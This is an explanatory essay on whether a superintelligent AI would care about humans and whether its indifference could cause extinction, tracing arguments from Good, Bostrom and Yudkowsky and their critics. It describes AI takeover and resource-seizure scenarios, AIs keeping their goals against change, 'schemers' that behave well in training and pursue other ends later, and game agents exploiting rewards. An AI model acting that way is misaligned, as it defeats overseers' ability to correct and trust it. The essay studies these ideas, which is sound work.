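# Would AI Serve Human Goals Without Being Designed To, and Could Its Indifference Cause Human Extinction?

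## What the claim says and where it came from

People who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence have argued since at least the 1990s that a machine far more capable than any human would serve human interests only if its makers gave it a reason to. Many of them add that a machine with no interest in people could end human life without meaning any harm, by using the energy, land and materials that people live on for something else. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* for the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper gives one of the shortest statements of the whole case. It argues that humans need scarce resources to survive, that an AI may have other uses for those resources, and that human survival becomes unlikely if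 those uses serve the AI's goals better than supporting human life does.

The argument takes half a minute to state but much longer to judge, because it combines several quite different kinds of claims, and people who reject its conclusion disagree about which one is false.

### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability in virtually every field, including science, planning and persuasion. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses almost the same definition and explains what it excludes. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, does not qualify because it was clever only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things that no individual can, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and a single person outperforms them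 at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time. The definition covers only ability. It must leave open what goals the system has and whether it feels anything, so that the argument does not assume its conclusion.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Someone saving for a house wants the money instrumentally, and would lose interest in it if houses were free. To "want" an outcome here means to work towards it, whether or not the system feels desire as people do. In his early papers, Bostrom called final goals "supergoals" or "top goals" and instrumental goals "subgoals".

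Indifference means giving human welfare no weight, positive or negative, for its own sake. An indifferent system might still treat people very well, but only as long as it had a use for them, much as a company that cares only about sales may work hard to keep its customers comfortable.

Takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world's future against human wishes. It does not have to involve extinction, since an AI could take over and keep humanity alive, in good conditions or bad.

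### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Intelligence does not bring concern for people. A system can be as capable as you like and still give human welfare no weight.
2. Training does not reliably instil that concern. Developers may try to build a system that cares about people and end up with one that does not.
3. Most open-ended goals call for resources, such as energy, matter and computing power.
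4. A superintelligence can take the resources it has a use for, whether or not people object.
5. Taking them on the scale it would want makes Earth unlivable for humans.
6. Nothing makes it spare us. It has no affection for people, and no bargain with them or fear of them that outweighs what it would gain.

If all six hold, a superintelligence whose makers failed to make it care about people would wipe out humanity, even though human death was never one of its goals. If any one of them does not hold, the argument fails, though people might still die out for some other reason.

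Premise 1 is one application of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, an intelligent machine isn't guaranteed to be good. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so we can't infer from it what the machines that companies actually build will be like.

Premise 2 concerns that gap, and its wording has had to change with the technology. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that it would be up to the designers of a superintelligence to specify its original motivations, which suggests somebody writing a goal into a program. Developers of current systems instead start with pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text. They then train it further towards the conduct they want. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system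 pursue what its designers or humanity want it to pursue. How well it works is partly an empirical question, and researchers can gather evidence on it before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Premise 3 depends heavily on the word "open-ended". A goal is open-ended if it can always be achieved to a greater degree, so that extra resources always help. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is open-ended, but "make me a cup of tea" does not seem to be. The premise is part of instrumental convergence, the wider claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share instrumental goals such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

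Premise 4 is about power. Bostrom thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would have no rival, could bring about almost any outcome, and could thwart any attempt to stop it. Max More, another philosopher, had already objected in 1998 that a superintelligence would need to work through the human economy.

As an example of what "taking resources" might look like in premise 5, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that superintelligent AIs with access to data networks and robots could harvest all available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. The word "all" matters here, because a machine that took a tenth of the sunlight would cause a much smaller calamity.

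Premise 6 is the easiest to overlook because the word "indifferent" nearly, but not fully, implies it. If an AI would give up very little of its own goals by leaving humans alive with a habitable Earth, a very small reason would be enough to save everyone, so the argument needs every such reason to be missing or too weak. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded to the hope that an AI might let people live simply because it had no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them. Part of his answer was that the biosphere holds a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another. On that view, an AI looking for fuel would not have to go out of its way to kill people.

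### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from people shifting between three conclusions that differ greatly in strength: that AI will not automatically be kind, that it will be harmful by default, and that the harm will be extinction.

The view that AI will not automatically be kind depends only on premise 1. It is a modest view that sceptics of AI catastrophe can share. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent advocate of the whole argument, once challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of its steps he denied. Caplan (2016) immediately agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

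"Harmful by default" is a bigger claim. The default is what happens if developers take ordinary care, use the methods they have, and make no special breakthrough in alignment. Bridges don't stay up automatically, but they do stay up by default, because engineers know how to build them. Yudkowsky (2006) made the same comparison in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He pointed out that an engineer doesn't have to show that bridges in general carry thirty-tonne vehicles, only to choose one design and understand it well enough to know that it will. Premise 2 concerns whether AI developers are in the position of bridge builders, and someone who thinks they are can accept premise 1 without being worried. Even if they are not, an AI that lacks concern for people does no great damage unless it also has a use for what people need and the power to get it, so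 the claim also depends on premises 3 and 4.

Yudkowsky used the term "giant cheesecake fallacy" for inferring what an AI will do from what it could do, without asking what it would want to do. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, and concludes that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. He found the same mistake in the argument that AI must not be built because it could exterminate us, and in the argument that it must be built because it could invent medicines that save millions.

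The extinction claim also requires premises 5 and 6. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) already distinguished extinction from takeover in its classification of disasters. A "bang" is a sudden disaster in which intelligent life from Earth dies out. In a "shriek", some advanced successor to present-day humanity emerges, but it realises only a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. A badly programmed superintelligence appears under both headings. The same programming mistake could lead it to annihilate humankind, or to take over and pursue the faulty goals it was given in a world where some kind of intelligent life continues.

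### Why indifference is different from malice

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a review of the debate for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, summarizes the danger from AI as one of indifference. ("Singularity" is the usual word in this literature for a break in history that superintelligence would bring about.) People building a new motorway bear ants no grudge, but they will destroy an anthill on the route without considering the ants at all. Eden found that nearly all the serious authors reject the picture of hostile machines that most people get from films. They think that expecting a machine to develop hatred spontaneously projects a human trait onto something that has no reason to have it.

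An AI is more likely to end up indifferent to people by accident than malicious towards them. Malice requires a goal that refers to people and counts their suffering as a gain, which is very specific, perhaps as specific as real benevolence. A system can be indifferent with any goal that leaves people out, as most of the goals one could write down do.

The difference between malice and indifference also affects what the machine would do. A malicious machine would spend effort hunting down the last survivors, while an indifferent one would have no reason to unless they were in the way, contained something useful, or threatened its plans. Indifference is in this respect milder, which is why the argument needs premises 5 and 6, while one that assumed malice could do without them.

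The anthill example illustrates indifference, but it is poor evidence that extinction would follow. Road builders who destroy one nest leave ants thriving on both sides of the road, and the species would die out only if the road covered everything. Eden's other examples are a little closer to the mark. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and they hunted the sea mink to extinction, in neither case out of ill will. He also suggested that the wider the gap in intelligence, the greater the indifference may be. That inference seems shaky because it rests on how one species of primate has treated other animals, in a text that elsewhere warns against expecting human traits in machines. People also spend money protecting animals far less intelligent than themselves.

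Yudkowsky's example of natural selection avoids that problem because natural selection is not human. He observed that it does not love you or hate you, and that it will not leave you alone either. It produces intricate and effective designs without regard for the welfare of the creatures concerned. Before the 1960s, many biologists expected evolution to have kinder results and devised ingenious arguments for why it should, but it did not. Because natural selection is not intelligent, the example cannot settle whether intelligence would make a difference.

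Eden also used "indifference" for a second danger, in which a well-meaning superintelligence does not know what people value most. It might decide, for instance, that everyone would be best off on hallucinogenic drugs. The definition used here excludes that case, because such a system gives human welfare a great deal of weight but is wrong about what it consists of.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

People feared losing control to machines before anyone explained why it might be fatal. In 1951, Alan Turing said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage, because thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

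The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The later problem is how to meet that condition. Yet in the sentence that heads organism.earth's page of quotations from him, Good says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

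In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was addressing a NASA-sponsored symposium. He argued that a machine of the sort Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, though perhaps not the most frightening one. He argued by analogy, asking his audience to think of the ways people treat animals, but did not explain why a superintelligence would want something that human survival stood in the way of.

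In 1998 the online magazine *Extropy* published comments on Vinge's essay by several writers, including Bostrom. He rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and choose a worthier purpose than the one it began with. He wrote that there is nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. This example contains premise 1 (great intelligence, pointless goal) and much of premise 3 (the goal uses matter without limit). Bostrom did not find it alarming, and added that the only implausible part was that anyone would choose to build such a superintelligence.

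Four years later, in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom described a case in which people do build a superintelligence and ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The request is an ordinary one, and Bostrom located the error in promoting a subgoal to the rank of supergoal. The person wanted the answer as one useful thing among many and would have given up only so much to get it, but the machine had no other goal to weigh against it. Bostrom also listed the possible "bangs" in a rough order of probability, offered for the sake of discussion. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody shuts down.

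Bostrom introduced the paperclip example in a 2003 paper and used it for two purposes. The first was to give an example of a completely arbitrary goal that a superintelligence might have and defend with all its power against attempts to change it. The second was to illustrate an accident in which a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine begins to transform "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

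Yudkowsky wrote the argument's best-known sentence in the 2006 draft already mentioned, which was later published as a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The AI neither hates nor loves you, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms" that it could use for something else. He was describing an AI that had mastered molecular nanotechnology, the construction of things atom by atom. He argued that such an AI would not need robot armies or blackmail because it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would be fatal for people unless it chose the arrangement with them in mind. This goes further than the anthill comparison, in which the ants are only in the way of the road, because here people are part of the building material. Yudkowsky also wrote in the chapter that, as of January 2006, he could find no major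 works on the subject to cite.

### Bostrom's change of view

Bostrom, who invented most of the famous examples, did not expect disaster from the start. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he allowed that a superintelligence might have unintended values, but only if somebody made a serious mistake. Otherwise it would have its creators' values and keep them. He even thought this made the far future easier to predict, because anyone who knew what the most influential people would value when superintelligence arrived would know roughly where the world was heading. He was calm about this even though he argued, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

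By 2003 he was more worried but had not reversed his position. He still thought catastrophe would require a "big mistake" or creators who built the machine to serve only themselves. He held that a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on not to deliberately give up its friendliness, because an agent judges every option, including a change to its own goals, by its current goals. The same reasoning implies that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal, which is why he attached such weight to the initial choice of goals. He concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible", because it could then help against other dangers, above all nanotechnology.

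Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed it as a study of how AI might develop and what risks it might pose to civilisation. In the book, Bostrom called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. The 1998 position had been that things would go well unless someone made a serious mistake, but Bostrom now thought it plausible that they would go badly unless someone succeeded at something difficult.

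The book's account of how goals go wrong helps explain the move. A commentary on the book, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes what Bostrom called perverse instantiation, in which programmers give a superintelligence a final goal that looks benign and it reaches the goal in a way they would have hated. This can happen if they miss just one implication of what they wrote. Such oversights are routine in programming and much less than the "serious mistake" of 1998. Bostrom's view on premise 1 had barely shifted in sixteen years, but he had lost confidence that competent people would get the goal right, and so had come to accept premise 2.

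He also did not claim that the default was extinction in particular. Under his 2002 definition, an existential catastrophe either annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, so a takeover that left people alive with no say in their future could count as one. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile published after the book, traced his interest in superintelligence back two decades to his time in the transhumanist movement, which looked forward to technology remaking human life. It also quoted the book's comparison of humans before an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb".

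## Whether greater intelligence would by itself bring concern for people

The defence of the first premise has changed less since the 1990s than the defences of the other five. The premise rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and this standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*.

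He qualified this claim. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A combination of intelligence and goal can also be possible but hard to build, whether the goal is human-friendly or strange.

"Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers include more in it. He illustrated the difference with an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no stand on that, because the man could still be extremely good at achieving his goals, and the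 concern is a machine with that ability.

The thesis draws some support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Believing that the stove is hot makes you pull your hand away only because you don't want to be burnt. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, and still have no motive to act on them. But Hume's theory is contested, and Bostrom did not want to depend on it. He argued that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Someone might also build a system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

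### One planner and two scoring functions

A planner small enough to check by hand shows how goals can be independent of intelligence. Suppose a program runs a workshop for three days, starting with one machine. Each day it can build one more machine, use all its machines to make paperclips, or use them all to make water filters, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible plans. A machine makes ten items a day. For each plan *p*, the program uses a model *M* of the workshop to predict what the plan would produce, then scores that prediction with a function *U*. It carries out the plan with the highest score, *U*(*M*(*p*)).

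Here are five of the plans, with their scores under two different versions of *U*:

| Plan for the three days | Score if *U* counts paperclips | Score if *U* counts filters |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, paperclips, paperclips | 30 | 0 |
| Build, paperclips, paperclips | 40 | 0 |
| Build, paperclips, filters | 20 | 20 |
| Build, filters, filters | 0 | 40 |
| Build, build, filters | 0 | 30 |

The paperclip version builds a machine on the first day and makes paperclips on the other two. Swap in the other *U*, leave every other line of code alone, and the program builds a machine and then makes filters. (Both start by adding a machine, which is instrumental convergence in miniature.)

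The program could be made more intelligent by giving it a year to plan for, a more accurate model, and a faster method than going through every plan. One version will then make more paperclips and the other more filters, but none of these improvements changes *U*. No amount of searching turns a paperclip counter into a filter counter, because the search doesn't evaluate whether paperclips are worth having.

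A program whose *U* counts water filters has no more concern for people than one whose *U* counts paperclips. It would go on making filters after everyone had clean water, or after everyone was dead. To have concern for people, it would need a *U* that rises as their lives go better, and somebody has to give it that *U*.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung finds much the same separation in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Engineers choose the reward, and they can train a system to become excellent at collecting almost any reward they choose. Some game-playing systems found an exploit and circled indefinitely, collecting reward without playing the game as its designers intended. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce a superintelligence's very broad abilities, and doubts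 that the reasoning applies to every other kind of training.

### Why understanding people is not enough

A superintelligence would probably know that its makers did not want the world turned into paperclips, as people often object. But it could know this without caring, just as a good swindler understands exactly what the victim hopes for. In the workshop program, *M* predicts what a plan would lead to, and *U* scores the result. If we extend *M* to cover the customers, the program will correctly predict that they would hate a certain plan, but the plan's score will stay the same unless *U* has a term for what customers feel.

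Even moral expertise would not by itself make an AI care about acting morally. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. Dung suggests that it might answer "What ought I to do?" better than anyone and write superb ethics papers without caring what it ought to do.

An AI that considers changing its goal would judge the change by the goal it already has. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, therefore expects that in most situations a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal even after considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead.

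There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read the paperclip maximiser's code and offers it a deal. If the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, the stronger AI will permanently maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips, which would be the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and every paperclip it comes across. Accepting yields more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Bostrom gave a milder case, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others who can inspect its goals will trust it. In both cases, changing the goal serves the old one, because someone else has the power to reward the change.

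People may find this hard to believe partly because the minds they know all evolved. Bostrom pointed out that even an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved too, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury or its offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also feel loyalty to its group and resent freeloaders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

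*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses evolution to argue against the orthogonality thesis. It holds that separating intelligence from values is artificial, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of animals, but it gives little comfort, since those values begin with the organism's own survival. An AI whose intelligence came with values in the same way would value whatever had served it during its development, and whether that included people would depend on how the development went.

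### The counting argument

The arguments so far show that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, but not that it is likely. The usual argument that it is likely relies on counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) sets out the reasoning: a superintelligent AI could end up with any of a vast range of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless we have a good reason to think that training favours those goals, we should expect the AI to end up with goals that are incompatible with human survival.

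Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute popularized this line of thought. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) paraphrased their view as saying that the vast majority of possible minds would not fit the "complex, fragile human value system" well enough to keep humans around. He thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them.

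The more complex human values are, the smaller the share of possible goals that match them. If it takes 100 yes-or-no choices to write a goal down, that goal is one of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, that could be written at the same length. Human values presumably take far more than 100 choices, and leaving one out can spoil the rest. Yudkowsky's example was an AI with the goal of maximising smiles, which might fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The share of goals that would leave people alive is larger, because a goal can do that without matching human values in detail, for example by giving people's survival even modest weight. Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, also disputed that ethical behaviour is especially hard to implement.

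*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes the counting itself. It responds directly to the researcher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which is about "schemers", AIs that behave well in training in order to pursue other ends later. Carlsmith observed that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, whereas a well-behaved system needs a fairly specific one, so there are in a sense "more" schemers for training to find.

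Belrose and Pope reply with a parody argument that neural networks should nearly always memorise their training examples instead of learning real patterns. A network that has learnt a pattern must give the right answers on new problems, while one that has memorised can give any answers, so there are vastly more ways to memorise than to learn. But in their example, a network does learn to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Among all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that gets even half of the others right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate.

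Solutions that fit the training data but fail on new examples do exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to find them, and got ones that were almost perfect on the training data but close to chance on new examples, with under 53 per cent right. Ordinary training from the same starting point avoided such solutions and produced a network that got 98.5 per cent right.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when we know no reason to favour one. This rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we count a die's six faces, each gets a probability of one sixth, but if we count every angle at which the die could come to rest, we should expect it to balance often on a corner. If we divide the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything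 has a 50 per cent chance.

They would also object to using the workshop program to represent a trained network. That program has a separate slot for its goal because it was written that way for the example. In their view, training produces a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and describing the system's goal is a way of summarising its behaviour. If so, a trained network has no separate slot that a random goal could fill.

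In comments on the essay, several people, including the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, defended a revised argument that weights possibilities by how readily training would produce them. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's internal numbers than complicated ones do, so a weighted count predicts that networks will learn to add. Its defenders think it still predicts goals that differ from ours, because a goal that includes human welfare is not especially simple.

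Another commenter cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that gives some support to each side. They trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learnt to run to the right and ignore the coin. So training produced the wrong goal where two goals fitted the examples. But moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to correct this, which would be surprising if training selected at random from the enormous number of rules that also fitted those games.

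The addition and coin examples leave a serious gap in the parody, because a superintelligence might know it was in training. Any goal would then give it a reason to behave well until training ended, so its good behaviour would no longer be evidence of which goal it had. But this isn't evidence that training would produce the wrong sort of goal in the first place, and Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

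The bare counting argument should make us suspicious because it uses no information about how AI is built, and I. J. Good could have made it in 1965. If we weight the possible goals by how likely training is to produce them, it becomes an argument about what training favours. That is premise 2, and the evidence on it has to come from trained systems. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a suitably modest conclusion from the range of possible goals. If agents with most possible goals would tend to pursue something dangerous, we should not be *extremely* confident, before deploying a new agent, that it won't.

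### Whether cleverer agents are kinder

Some critics think premise 1 is false, or at least that greater intelligence strongly tends to make agents more decent. The economist Scott Sumner has suggested that agents grow more ethical as they grow more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that this trend will continue beyond the human level, according to *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a sceptical response to him.

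Whether the trend would continue depends on its cause. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined three ways in which intelligence might lead an agent to treat others better: it may see that kindness is to its advantage, acquire a lasting kind disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each route either insufficient, or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless someone designed for it.

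Their case is strongest against the claim that self-interest would make a superintelligence benevolent. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Lincoln Cannon, 2010) summarises a talk in which Fox explained that this kind of benevolence depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward. Humans can do that to one another because they are roughly equal in power, but they may be unable to do it to a superintelligence. If cleverer humans behave better because they see more clearly what they stand to lose, the trend should stop, and perhaps reverse, once an agent has little to lose.

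Dung reports a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suspects that responding well to evidence and responding well to moral considerations have a common root. As evidence, Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, an AI with high general intelligence might have a moral sensitivity that would be hard to remove without damaging the rest of its mind. Railton doesn't say that every superintelligence must be moral, and his view is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it would make the thesis matter much less in practice. His evidence may not carry over to AI, because it comes from human brains, which evolved in societies where getting on with others was one of the main uses of intelligence.

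### Müller and Cannon on two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that a system could be brilliant at pursuing a fixed goal, but deny that it would be the superintelligence people fear. They reconstruct the argument for existential risk as having two premises, that superintelligent AI would be out of human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, the first premise requires general intelligence, meaning the kind humans have but more of it. The second is plausible only for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to a given end. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

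Go programs already play far better than any human and threaten nobody, because they take nothing outside the board into account. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to take into account facts beyond the game, for example that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program and list thoughts it could have under the standard story, such as robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing all humans to improve its chances. They also list thoughts that the story seems to rule out, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". A system that can work out what is relevant to winning ought to be able to consider whether winning is worth it. People often do this, as when an adult lets a child win at chess because the point was for both to enjoy themselves.

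Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could think about all of this, but denies that it would reach the conclusions Müller and Cannon expect. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that belief is false. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, negative utility means fewer wins. If killing all humans would not affect its record, then the statement that killing them has negative utility, other things being equal, is also false, and the agent is right to reject it.

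The difference between looking for new means and giving up a final goal answers the complaint that the line between the permitted and forbidden thoughts is arbitrary. When the workshop program looks beyond its workshop, it gets a bigger *M* and a longer list of plans, but it still scores them all with the same *U*. The adult who lets a child win at chess hasn't given up a final goal either, because winning was never what the adult most wanted.

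The reply cannot show that a general intelligence with a fixed final goal is a realistic kind of mind. Humans are the best-studied general intelligence, and they seem to revise their deepest aims. Dung suggests comparing fixed final goals to biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons away. The comparison works for most people most of the time, but hunger strikers are a difficult case for it. Häggström thinks that human flexibility may be confusion, since people don't know what their final goals are, or whether they have any, and try out one after another. If so, an AI that learnt its goals from experience might be confused in the same way.

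The objection is also less reassuring than it seems. Müller and Cannon grant that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. Anyone who thinks such a system could outmanoeuvre humanity can still worry about it without calling it "superintelligence".

### Whether moral truth could move a machine

Häggström acknowledges that his reply could fail if there are objective moral truths. In that case, "negative utility" need not mean whatever the Go program happens to care about, and the program could be mistaken about killing people. But this would protect people only if three things were all true: moral truths exist independently of anyone's goals (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them (he calls this cognitivism), and knowing them compels the agent to act on them (internalism). He calls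 this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but admits that his case for stable goals is partly circular, since it assumes that an agent can keep a goal such as making paperclips even after learning moral truths.

These are respectable views in philosophy. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since realists are, in Dung's view, more likely than others to reject internalism.

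Even together, the two views may not imply that a machine would be restrained. Many internalists say only that moral judgement motivates someone who is psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung argues that the unconditional version, on which moral judgement always motivates, doesn't help either. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. A strict internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would say that the professor is only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgements. In the same way, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist would conclude that the remark was insincere.

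I think this is right about internalism as most philosophers mean it, which is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. Häggström's package requires the stronger claim that sufficient intelligence *causes* a mind to have judgements of the kind that motivate. Bostrom had already pointed out that even if fully grasping a moral fact guaranteed the motive to act on it, an agent could be superb at planning yet lack the faculty needed to grasp such facts fully. *Against Coercion* (2026) qualifies the hopeful view in a similar way, claiming that, given moral realism, an AI will follow objective values if it is a "genuine moral agent". This doesn't imply that every superintelligence would be one.

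### Petersen's route from learning to ethics

The most original argument that a superintelligence would be kind does not assume moral realism. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) plays devil's advocate against Bostrom's 2014 book, using ideas that Bostrom accepts.

He starts from the difficulty of writing down even a slightly abstract goal. A machine told to maximise paperclips would need to know whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether something is still a paperclip if nobody is left who has paper to clip. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn its final goal.

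Petersen argues that a machine could learn its final goals by seeking coherence, which means making everything it believes and wants fit together. People seem to do something like this when they work out what they really want from life. One objection is that learning requires a standard of success, and whatever standard the machine used would be its real final goal. Petersen replies that coherence is too formal to count as a goal.

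Coherence has to extend over time. Petersen illustrates this with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. Street's character, Hortense, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. Someone who has to force her future self to follow her plans is not planning well, so a coherent agent treats its future selves as partners.

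Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and its descendants. Petersen argues that if the machine shares a purpose with its successors, it also shares one with its predecessors, including the humans who designed it. It can work out why they wanted paperclips and why they would stop wanting them. The designers' purposes are not sharply separate from other people's, and the machine eventually has to find a coherent way to fit together the goals of all creatures. Petersen suggests that this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

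Petersen's argument seems to me weak where it steps back from successors to predecessors. A paperclip maximiser has a practical reason to make sure that its successors share its goal, since they will be the ones making the paperclips. It has no such reason to care what its predecessors wanted. It would have one if its task were to find out what they had meant, but then its good behaviour would result from the designers having given it that task. The argument may therefore bear more on premise 2 than on premise 1, since it suggests that a machine which has to learn its goal from people could end up with a decent one.

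Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to his argument, that a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to cause as much suffering as possible seems conceivable. He also concedes that someone might specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, and that if such a simple goal could support a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

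### If superintelligences did converge on morality

If the hopeful view is true and every sufficiently intelligent mind ends up acting on the correct morality, whether humans survive depends on what that morality is.

Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the correct morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure and least pain. A superintelligence that followed it would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggested a compromise for the case where people can still choose the machine's values: convert almost the whole accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, and keep the Milky Way for ourselves. But under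 full convergence nobody could make this compromise, because the machine would do what was right regardless of what its makers had asked for. *Against Coercion* also points out this loss of control and describes alignment of this kind as the exact opposite of today's approach.

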